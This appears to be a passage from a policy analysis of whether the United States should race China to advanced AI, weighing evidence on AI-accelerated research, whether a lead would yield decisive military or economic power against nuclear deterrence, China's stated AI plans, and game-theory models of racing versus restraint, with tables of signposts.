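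That conclusion depends on the return to research. At Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate of 1.9, the threshold would drop to about 8%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. The comparison is rough, because Ho and Whitfill's estimate covers only research labour, while Cunningham and colleagues include compute. The gain per point also seems to be rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate what the newest models add.

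Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not yet reached the threshold, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so they do not independently confirm it. Two of the economists behind the calculation wrote in a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for full automation. A company can therefore truthfully announce that recursive self-improvement has begun even if it is nowhere near an explosion.

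Researchers also disagree about how much faster staff would have to work to double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take a gain about ten times the one it had observed, or about 40-fold if the staff's own figure of fourfold is right. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a speedup of about fivefold in researchers' work would be enough. If Redwood and the staff are both right, progress should already be close to twice as fast.

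Measured progress does not show a sustained doubling, which would raise the yearly gain on Epoch AI's index from about 14 points to about 28. An independent METR test also gave modest results. It used a project whose contributors had made the training of a small language model 33 times as fast, with roughly 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six AI models then tried to improve an already highly optimised version and made only small contributions. The test was hard because few easy gains were left.

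Forecasts have grown bolder more quickly than the measurements have changed. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that its timelines had shortened only slightly. Its November update, listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". That title is a prediction about the coming year and does not show that an explosion has begun.

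All of these measurements concern AI in general or American companies, while the premise is about the gap between countries. Comparisons between countries do not support it so far. China's lag on CAISI's tests did not grow between April and June, while Claude did a growing share of Anthropic's research, but two months is too short to test the premise.

### Signposts

A government should watch for faster progress as well as more automation, because a company can automate most of its research and still be held back by a shortage of compute or human reviewers. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers an upward curve in benchmark results the clearest signal. He also suggests watching the price of compute, which should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips, though strong demand from ordinary customers could also raise it.

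The table gives readings that would count for and against the premise. The cut-offs are far from the latest readings so that one unusual model could not easily trigger them.

| Signpost | Reading that would strengthen the premise | Reading that would weaken it | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the top score on Epoch AI's index | At least 28 points a year, sustained for a year | Still about 14 a year after AI leads most research | About 14 a year (Epoch AI, September 2026) |
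| Research productivity gained per index point | Above 15% in two successive models | Below 9% and falling | About 9%, probably an overestimate (Cunningham and colleagues) |
| Share of research led by AI, rated by outsiders | Above 75% at several companies | Below 50% with no growth for a year | 26% at Anthropic, rated by its own models |
| Compute needed for useful experiments | Small experiments reliably predict frontier results | Experiments must grow in step with frontier models | Unknown (Chan and colleagues) |
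| China's lag on CAISI's general tests | Over 12 months in two consecutive evaluations | Still under eight months a year after American companies automate most research | Six months for GLM-5.2 (CAISI, July 2026) |

The companies hold most of the information about automation. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases, and warns that an explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring standard reports on how much research AI does and how companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI labour. Without such reports, a government might learn that research had accelerated only when a new model came out, and a company could delay that release by months by keeping its best systems for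 internal use.

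## Whether a wide lead would give decisive power

A country with a wide lead in AI would still have to turn it into power over a rival with nuclear weapons and a large economy. Many advocates of racing treat this step as almost automatic, but specialists in nuclear strategy are much more doubtful.

### A threshold or a gap

People who expect AI to give decisive power may be making either of two claims. The threshold claim is that AI of a certain level gives its owner decisive power over everyone who has not reached that level, however close behind they are. The gap claim is that the owner has to be far ahead of others to have that power.

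*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory model of the race, relies on the threshold claim. In the model, a country that builds AGI and keeps it aligned dominates the second country in every domain and need not fear retaliation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the gap claim with numbered capability levels, where a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one just below its own level.

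The lead needed to open a given gap in capability depends on how fast AI is improving. If AI rises one level every two months, a rival eight months behind is four levels behind, and a leader that needs a gap of 15 levels has to be 30 months ahead. If research sped up until each level took two weeks, a rival eight months behind would be about 17 levels behind.

The best strategy depends on which claim is true. If the threshold claim is true, a lead of a few weeks could be enough, and speed matters most. If the gap claim is true, a narrow lead gives little power, and the leader has to prevent theft and copying until it is far ahead.

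Both claims could also be false. A rival's defences may depend on physical barriers, such as the depth of the ocean or a net over a truck, that better AI may not overcome. Even if the threshold claim is true, a leader eight months ahead has only eight months to use its advantage before the rival crosses the same threshold. Whether that is long enough depends largely on how much physical work remains once the AI exists.

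| Route to decisive power | What AI would have to do | Physical steps that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Defeating a second strike | Find nearly every weapon that could retaliate, and help stop the rest | Build sensors, missiles and interceptors, then hit every target almost at once |
| Cyber attack | Break into military networks and stay hidden | Few for the attack itself, but military force to exploit it before the victim recovers |
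| New weapons | Design something the rival cannot counter | Test it, build factories and train units |
| Economic outgrowth | Automate most labour | Build power plants, factories and robots |

### The nuclear test

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons can resist most other kinds of pressure. Between nuclear powers, they said, the outcome of a dispute depends less on who is stronger than on who cares more and will accept a higher risk of nuclear war. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet this gives Washington little influence over Moscow on matters Russia considers vital.

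The political scientist James Fearon reaches a similar conclusion in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that a state could escape retaliation only with a first strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence, and that AGI is unlikely to provide either. Pimpale (2026) takes the opposite view in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s.

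Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and the sea is full of other noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater.

To find submarines, AI could combine faint signals that human analysts miss, such as sounds, disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field and slight surface wakes. Pimpale proposes a large constellation of radar satellites to spot the wakes, and other satellites with lasers that could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine, because satellites can reveal its position only temporarily. This equipment has to be in place before the AI can use it. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028.

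The rival could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can also keep their submarines near home, where their own forces protect them. Fearon mentions a suggestion that countries could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Baikal, where enemy navies couldn't reach them. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, but never good enough for a disarming strike.

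**Mobile launchers.** Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. AI is better suited to finding these, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Even an approximate location would help. In unclassified models of an attack on these launchers, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so a smaller area requires fewer warheads.

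The countermeasures are cheap. The defender can hang nets over roads, build dummy trucks, and move the real ones faster, at night or under cloud. In open country, doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area it could reach in a given time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that many such measures need no advanced technology, so a country far behind in AI could still use them.

**Silos.** The attacker knows where the silos are, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit, and the attacker's missiles have to arrive before the rival launches on warning. Pimpale suggests using submarine-launched missiles on low trajectories, which could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, and cyber operations to confuse the rival's warning systems.

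**Missile defence.** A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time the defence has to detect it, distinguish its warheads from decoys, and hit objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

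Pimpale thinks AI could reverse the cost advantage that attackers have over missile defense. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to build more. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender could station tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

Pimpale's own figures do not fully support a tenfold cut. At two American rocket companies, research and development account for 28% to 48% of spending, and administration for 21% to 22%. If AI did all of that work for free, a $10 million interceptor would still cost $3 million to $5 million. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by about 70% to 80%. He gives a reason to expect some of that fall. A device that satellites use to measure their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may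 cost only a few thousand.

He also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. A rival eight months behind in AI would soon be building cheaper missiles too, so his argument holds only if the gap is very wide.

Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances. Fearon adds that a country worried about missile defence could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance.

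An attacker might try to block the order to retaliate rather than stop the weapons themselves. The American nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, and some countries bury command bunkers 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which may order them to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead. A cyber attack is more likely to delay a response than to prevent it, though a delay could give the attacker time to reach more targets.

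### Three warheads out of 300

Suppose a rival has 300 deliverable warheads and a first strike destroys 99% of them. The three left could destroy three cities. If the strike instead has a 99% chance of destroying each warhead, independently of the others, the number of survivors varies around an average of three, and the chance that none survives is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The last column of the table adds a missile defence that stops 90% of the surviving warheads.

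| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number left | Chance that none is left | Chance that none lands, with missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Almost zero | 5% |
| 99% | 3 | 5% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% | 97% |

Real failures would probably come in groups. An attacker that missed one submarine would miss every warhead on board, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200. For the same average number of missed warheads, grouping makes complete success more likely but a failure much worse.

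Governments and scholars disagree about how many warheads must survive a first strike to deter it. Most academic specialists think a strike that left even 10% of Russian or Chinese weapons would be useless, because those weapons would still devastate the United States. Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that Washington would not risk one major city to win a war with China. But American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", which treats the loss of two cities as very different from the loss of 20. On that view, AI that reduced the number of surviving warheads from 300 to three would make American threats more credible, even though it would not make a fully disarming strike possible.

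*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for this gamble. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

where *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, *D* is the harm if it does not, and *I* is the initial cost. If *I* is negligible, a 74% chance of success requires a prize worth 35% of the harm. At 97%, the prize has to be worth only 3% of it.

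A leader would also have to trust the estimate of *π*. A state can test individual missiles and sensors but cannot rehearse an attack on all of a rival's forces at once. Fearon does not see how even AGI could reliably estimate the odds of a plan that has thousands of uncertain steps and cannot be realistically tested. Lalwani doubts that a president would risk the country on an AI system's claim to have found every Chinese nuclear weapon.

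Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues that some of the search problems may be impossible for any computer to solve, because the attacker lacks information and the defender can add decoys. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he also expects AI to make deception more effective and to act as a "fog of war machine". Winter-Levy is not sure he would go as far as Geist about the limits of computers.

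The sceptics have the better case as long as the rival has time to respond. Satellites, drones and interceptors would give it years of warning. A sudden improvement in how the United States analyses data it already collects might give none, as Winter-Levy concedes. Such a breakthrough would help most against mobile launchers, on which data is plentiful, and much less against submarines, for which the attacker lacks the sensors. It would therefore be more dangerous for a country that relied mainly on trucks and silos than for one with many submarines at sea.

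### Cyber attack

Cyber attack requires the least construction, because an attacker can copy software instantly. Fearon expects most of its effects on nuclear forces to be temporary because the victim would repair its systems, so the attacker would have to follow up with bombs or overthrow the government. He thinks a country could greatly help its conventional forces for a short time if it could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its rival's. If both countries had such tools, neither could be sure its own systems would work, which might make each less willing to start a war.

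The closest observed case of one developer reaching a powerful capability before everyone else comes from tests by UK AISI. In April 2026 it found that one company's model could complete a simulated attack on a network, and in May it found that a second company's model could too. Judging by public tests, the first company was alone in having this ability for about a month.

This is some evidence against the idea that whoever first reaches a new level of AI will be the only one to have it for long. It is weak evidence about countries, because both companies were American. In July, China's Kimi K3 was still clearly behind the best American models in simulated network attacks. UK AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for leading open-weight models. At that lag, those models would have matched the April result between August and November, but only if they made the same jump.

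Either company could also have had its model for months before UK AISI tested it, so the time when only one company had the ability could have been longer or shorter than a month.

A month might be enough for a prepared state to set up hidden access to a rival's networks, which it could keep after the rival's AI caught up. But the longer an intruder stays, the more likely the victim is to find it, and Winter-Levy warns that a victim might mistake an intrusion into nuclear command systems for the start of a first strike. A model that succeeds in a simulation also may not be able to get into real nuclear command systems, parts of which have no connection to outside networks. No government is known to have tried to use that month's advantage to gain power over another state, so we can't tell from this case whether it would have worked.

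### New weapons and slow armies

AI might design a weapon that no rival could counter, but Fearon argues that a design is not enough. In his example of drone swarms, the state also needs factories, production methods and thousands of decisions about how its forces will use the drones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that robotics is advancing comparatively slowly, so AI may not speed up weapons production much in the near future.

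Early users of a new weapon can still win important battles. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine resist Russia. But Fearon expects AI to favour defenders on land, because attackers have to cross open ground under fire that AI would make more accurate. Biological weapons need far less industry, but a state that released an infectious disease would have to protect its own population from it. He makes an exception for AI that could reliably control people's minds, but he considers such AI fanciful.

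*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) uses the history of electricity to argue that AI will change military power slowly. It classes electricity and AI as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have many uses and bring most of their benefits only after other technologies change to fit them. Factories, for example, gained little when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned their equipment so that each machine had its own motor.

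Armed forces also adopted electricity gradually. Inventors developed the electric dynamo in 1871 and the steam turbine generator in 1884. Electricity played a notable part in the First World War, and its military uses kept growing between the wars, in radio, searchlights, submarine engines and gun aiming. It also increased military power indirectly by making the factories that supplied the armed forces more productive.

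Slow change can still favour one side. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to exploit the technology fully. Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe therefore reject the view that laggards always catch up quickly. If they are right, a sudden victory is less likely, but the country with the stronger industrial base could still gain a lasting advantage. It is unclear which country has the stronger base for AI, since the United States has far more compute and China installs far more robots.

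Advocates of dominance can reply that AI will shorten the delay. Electricity needed new wiring and machines, but armed forces that already have computers can install AI much faster. AI could also do much of the engineering and planning that made earlier changes slow. According to Segal, Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran by early 2026, about three years after Anthropic first released it. China has a policy of military-civil fusion to move such technologies into its armed forces quickly. These examples concern the adoption of a tool, which is much easier than reorganising an army around it.

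If both sides' armed forces took five years instead of ten to adopt a new kind of AI, a rival eight months behind would still finish eight months after the leader, so the shorter delay would not by itself add to the leader's advantage. The leader would gain much more only if it adopted AI faster than the rival did, or if those eight months were enough to win a war.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

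A leader might gain decisive power without attacking anyone if AI automated most labour and the leader's economy grew until its rivals' economies were insignificant by comparison. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey of AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

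Even extraordinary growth would take years to produce such a gap. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 5%, the faster one is ten times as large after about 11 years and 1,000 times as large after about 32.

A 1,000-fold gap might not be decisive either. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about that advantage over North Korea, yet have little success in coercing it. Similarly, China might give way to Washington on trade but refuse to stop an AI programme it considered vital to its survival.

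North Korea is an imperfect comparison because none of its rivals has the technology to stop its missiles reliably. A country with an economy many times larger than China's could afford the satellites and interceptors that Pimpale describes. Economic growth could therefore make the nuclear route possible after a decade or more, but China would see the construction and could expand its own forces during that time.

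### Signposts

Outsiders can observe many of the physical steps, which makes them more useful as signposts than test scores. As before, the thresholds are judgements.

| Signpost | Reading that would strengthen the premise | Reading that would weaken it | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine tracking | A navy follows all of a rival's missile submarines on patrol for months | Submarines still escape detection after large radar constellations are working | No public case; first American radar satellite due in 2028 (Pimpale) |
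| Cost of missile defence | An interceptor costs less than the missile and decoys it has to stop | Costs fall by less than half after AI does most of the design work | About $3.5 trillion for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles (80,000 Hours) |
| Time from a weapon's design to its use by combat units | Under a year for a major system | Still over five years after AI does most engineering | Unknown |
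| Exclusive cyber capability | Only one country's models can finish a new simulated attack for at least a year | A rival country's model matches it within six months | A second American company matched the first in about a month (UK AISI) |
| Economic growth | The leader grows 20 percentage points a year faster than its rival for three years | Growth hardly changes after AI automates most office work | Not observed |

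A navy that learned to track every enemy submarine would keep that ability secret, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that submarines are safe. A rival's behaviour may be easier to see. If China suddenly built many more launchers and decoys, or moved its submarines closer to home, it might have learned that its forces were vulnerable. It might also be reacting to false American claims about AI.

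## Whether the rival is running the same race

Advocates of racing believe that China would seek a decisive advantage through AI if the United States held back, and would do serious harm with it. Chinese leaders have wanted to lead the world in AI since at least 2017, and several Chinese companies openly pursue AGI. But most of the government's plans are about using AI across the economy, and there is little sign of a state project to reach AGI first.

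### What the Chinese government has published

The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, issued in 2017 by China's cabinet, the State Council, is the founding document of Chinese AI policy. It calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and sets three goals for China: to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, to lead the world in some technologies by 2025 and to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also seeks a "first-mover advantage" and stronger national defence. The plan admits that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

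One of its targets was a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. According to VietnamPlus' *Ngành AI Trung Quốc vượt 180 tỷ USD* (2026), the industry had passed 1.2 trillion yuan (about $180 billion) by December 2026. If officials still define the core industry the same way, China met the target about four years early.

The State Council's main targets are now about adoption. Its *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus, sets targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the second target as integrating AI across 90% of the economy, which overstates it. The council's examples of smart devices include phones and cars, so China could come close to the target while many of its workplaces hardly used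 AI. An industry ministry official said in December 2026 that just over 30% of large manufacturers used AI.

As Transformer points out, AI Plus never mentions AGI or superintelligence, but it covers more than adoption. The State Council also calls for research on basic theory and new model designs, better AI chips and very large computing clusters. It promises more public money and "patient capital", meaning money from investors who will wait years for a return, but gives no amounts.

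China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which its legislature passed in March 2026, puts more weight on frontier AI. It mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and has a chapter on computing power. The government pledges "extraordinary measures" to become a world leader in AI and other advanced technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The defence publisher Janes reports that the plan also prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI, unmanned systems and networked information.

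Analysts disagree most about the five-year plan's promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* says that the Chinese phrase has appeared in AI plans since 2017 and is better translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". On that reading, the Chinese government may only want systems that can do many kinds of task. The promise has no date, budget or responsible agency, so it is weak evidence of a race under either translation.

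The Chinese government also presents itself as a supporter of global rules. In AI Plus, the State Council describes AI as an "international public good", offers to help poorer countries build their own capabilities and wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing it. But the council proposes no limit on how capable AI systems may become, and a country that is behind can gain from rules that bind the leader, so these proposals do not show that China would accept limits on itself.

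None of these documents settles what China would do with a decisive advantage. Advocates of racing usually base their fear of harm on how the Communist Party governs at home. VandeHei writes that Chinese officials want AI they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy. That supports the fear of harm to people in China, but it is much weaker evidence that Beijing would try to rule other countries.

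### What Chinese companies want and can afford

The companies are more ambitious than the official plans. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective. Transformer reports similar ambitions at DeepSeek and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu).

Chinese AI companies have had far smaller budgets than their American competitors. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion by May 2026, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Spending has since risen at the largest Chinese companies. According to *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*, a November column on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, ByteDance plans capital spending of up to $70 billion, and Tencent's capital spending rose by 176% in a year.

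Much of that money may go towards serving customers rather than training frontier models. According to the same column, ByteDance's Doubao chatbot used 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, almost three times the daily figure at the end of 2025. ByteDance's Liang Rubo has admitted that the company's language model trails the leading foreign models.

"AGI" may mean something different to Chinese companies and scientists. Many American developers expect to reach it by giving language models more compute. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts this will work and thinks a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, agrees. If Beijing acted on their view, it would put more money into robots and less into the giant training runs that worry Washington.

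The government's current lack of interest in AGI is only partly reassuring, because a company could still reach AGI without any state plan, and the state could then take it over. The State Council wrote in 2017 that military and civilian researchers should share their results with each other.

### Deployment or the frontier

Many analysts think China is mainly pursuing deployment. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the United States and China are on different paths. He expects an "asymmetric" split, in which American companies keep the best models while Chinese companies spread cheaper ones around the world and build AI into machines and factories. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise finds Chinese developers competing on "other axes of progress". Brookings researcher Kyle Chan lists these as efficiency, adoption and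 the use of AI in physical products.

China has strong domestic reasons to focus on deploying AI. Its population has shrunk for four years in a row, which makes robots attractive, and its economy suffers from weak demand. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

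The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research institute, argues that Beijing is combining deployment and AGI in a single state-directed project rather than choosing between them, and that Chinese planners have counted AGI as part of the frontier since 2017. Chinese policy gives this view some support. In December 2026 the industry ministry announced work on high-performance chips, basic algorithms and "world models", which predict how an environment will change, according to 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона* (2026).

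A shortage of chips could explain much of the evidence that China is focused on deployment. A government that wanted AGI but could not get enough compute might also promote efficient models, robots and widespread use, because it can compete in those areas. Brookings cites both industry constraints and government policy as causes of China's approach, and the two are hard to separate while the shortage lasts.

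The best available evidence on whether China is racing to AGI is Beijing's refusal to admit most of the H200 chips that Washington has offered. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought the first country to build it would dominate the rest, would have strong reasons to take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Beijing could still be preparing for a longer contest in which China needs chips that no foreign government can cut off. Transformer also reports that the government had made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a state-led AGI project would need. The evidence therefore suggests that China's leaders want a strong position in AI but are not rushing to reach AGI first.

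Leopold Aschenbrenner, the best-known advocate of racing, also wrote as if China had not yet made a full effort. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he said the situation could change "if and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI".

Such a change could come quickly. Kahl puts about 70% of the world's AI compute in American hands. If five American companies had equal shares of that, each would have 14% of the world's total. A Chinese project that pooled every chip China has would have 10%, or about 70% as much as any one of the five. Beijing could not use all those chips, because many are serving customers and chips of different makes are hard to combine. Even so, a state project could have far more compute than any Chinese developer has today.

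Chinese leaders could order such a project in weeks, but new American data centres and export controls take years to have their full effect. American policymakers therefore cannot base a long-term strategy only on what Chinese leaders want today. This is a reason to prepare for China to start racing, but not evidence that it has.

### Two games

An advocate can argue that China's present intentions hardly matter, because the United States is better off racing no matter what China does. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, so both race, although both would be better off if neither did.

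Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone, and races only if it fears that the other side will.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how changing the payoffs can turn one game into the other. They begin with payoffs that reflect the advocates' view: 3 to each side for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 to each side for a two-sided race, and 0 for restraint alone. They then lower the payoff for a two-sided race to 1 because of its catastrophic risks. Finally, they lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage.

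They conclude from those numbers that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is correct only if "dominant" means better whatever China does. If China holds back, the United States gets 3 whether it races or not. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse, and it is better when China races, so a government with any doubt that China will hold back should still race.

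The same result follows from expected values. Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. Restraint is worth 3*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Racing is therefore worth 1 − *p* more than restraint, and the two are equal only if China is certain to hold back.

If racing alone were worth 2, racing would no longer be the safe choice. It would be worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint would be better whenever *p* was above one half. There is a good case for this lower value. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing endangers even the likely winner, but their numbers include that danger only when both sides race. A state that raced alone would have more time to be careful, but it could still lose control of its systems or provoke a war.

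The paper later solves the problem differently, by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. The increase reflects the benefits of cooperation and deterrence, such as shared safety research and a lower risk of war. Restraint is then the better choice if the probability that China holds back is more than one-third, and the game is a trust dilemma.

| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Restraint is better if the rival's chance of restraint is |
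|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never high enough |
| Two-sided race made less valuable | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never high enough |
| Racing alone also made less valuable | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Never high enough (equal at 100%) |
| Racing alone worth 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Above 1/2 |
| Benefits of cooperation added | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Above 1/3 |
| Katzke and Futerman, with 2 for the lone racer | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Above 1/9 |

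The values in the last row need correcting. As printed, Katzke and Futerman's table gives 2 to the state that holds back alone and 0 to the state that races alone. Restraint would then be best whatever the rival did, which contradicts their description of a trust dilemma. Their argument works if the two numbers are swapped.

The benefits of cooperation in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final version depend on the two sides working together. If the United States slowed down and hoped that China would do the same, neither would gain shared research or agreed safety rules, and mutual restraint would be worth closer to 3 than to 5. The final version therefore supports negotiating an agreement much more than holding back without one.

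They also mention the possibility that human extinction would be worse than a rival's victory, but set it aside. This possibility could change the result even without cooperation. If a two-sided race were worth −1 and racing alone 3, the United States would get −1 by racing against a Chinese project and 0 by holding back. Restraint would then never be worse than racing.

These numbers are illustrations, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on more than their order. The most important question is whether racing alone is better than mutual restraint. There is good reason to think it is, and to see a prisoner's dilemma, if a lead would bring decisive power and the leader could keep control of its AI. There is much less reason for anyone who doubts either premise.

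The model also treats the two countries as equals, although China has less compute and would probably lose an open race. For China, racing and losing may be hardly better than not racing. If a two-sided race were worth only 0.2 to China in the final version, China would prefer restraint as long as the United States was more than about 9% likely to hold back. None of these versions includes China's option of letting its companies follow a few months behind at much lower cost, which is roughly what they do now.

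### Whether racing makes the rival race

The calculations so far assume that China's choice does not depend on America's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it does, because an American race would give China grounds to fear domination and could convince Chinese leaders that mutual restraint was impossible. If the United States raced because it wrongly believed that China was racing, it could therefore cause China to race.

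If they are right, the case for restraint is much stronger. Suppose China can see what the United States is doing and will certainly race if the United States does. In the version where racing alone is worth 3, the United States gets 1 if it races. If it holds back, it gets 3 multiplied by the chance that China holds back in return, so restraint is better if that chance is above one-third. Even with the advocates' original values, restraint is better if the chance is above two-thirds.

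The historical evidence for this effect is suggestive, because each side used the other's plans to justify its own. In 2017 China's State Council justified its AI plan partly by pointing out that the major developed countries were treating AI as a matter of national competitiveness and security. Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to that plan, which defence contractors and technology companies soon cited in Washington.

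The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 seems to have had a similar effect. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when it came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is only one remark, but it describes a plausible way for an American race to weaken the Chinese who favour restraint.

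The fivefold rise in mentions of AI between the last two five-year plans is harder to interpret. According to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), the latest plan is the first since the United States restricted advanced chips, but also the first since the current kind of AI became popular. Chinese planners would probably have paid far more attention to AI after ChatGPT even without the restrictions. *Forum* adds that China's official ambitions in high technology go back decades.

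Some evidence, however, suggests that American pressure has affected how China gets its compute more than what it wants to do with it. More than three years of American chip controls have not led to a visible Chinese project to build AGI. AI Plus came out a month after the American plan and still concentrated on adoption, though officials had probably written most of it before the American plan appeared. China's clearest response to the pressure has been to make more chips at home.

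No one knows whether American restraint would lead to Chinese restraint, because the United States has not tried it. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but a dialogue does not by itself limit either country's AI development. Advocates of dominance can fairly say that China might use a pause to catch up.

American fears may also persist whatever China does. Qian finds that many people in Washington still believe China is catching up, although tests have consistently put its models months behind American ones. If such beliefs drive American policy, the United States could race against a rival that is not racing, as has happened with earlier technologies.

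### Signposts

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judged in 2025 that no AGI race had begun, citing low government investment in frontier systems, the continued movement of researchers between countries and the many developers who published their weights. These three factors, along with chips and official plans, can serve as indicators of whether a race has begun.

| Signpost | Reading that would suggest China is racing | Reading that would suggest it is not | Latest reading |
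|---|---|---|---|
| Control of compute | The government pools several companies' chips for one training project | Competing companies keep their own chips through 2028 | No concerted move to centralise by May 2026, according to Transformer |
| Official goals | A national plan gives AGI a date, a budget and a responsible agency | Adoption targets remain the main numerical goals | One clause on "general artificial intelligence" |
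| Imports of American chips | Beijing admits all it can get and sends most to frontier developers | Beijing keeps refusing them while Chinese chips are scarce | About 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong, as CNA reported |
| Open weights | The state orders leading companies to stop publishing | Companies keep publishing their best models | China still has the best cheap open models, according to VandeHei |
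| Movement of researchers | The state bars staff at leading companies from foreign travel and jobs | Researchers move freely in both directions | Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the US in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, according to Qian |

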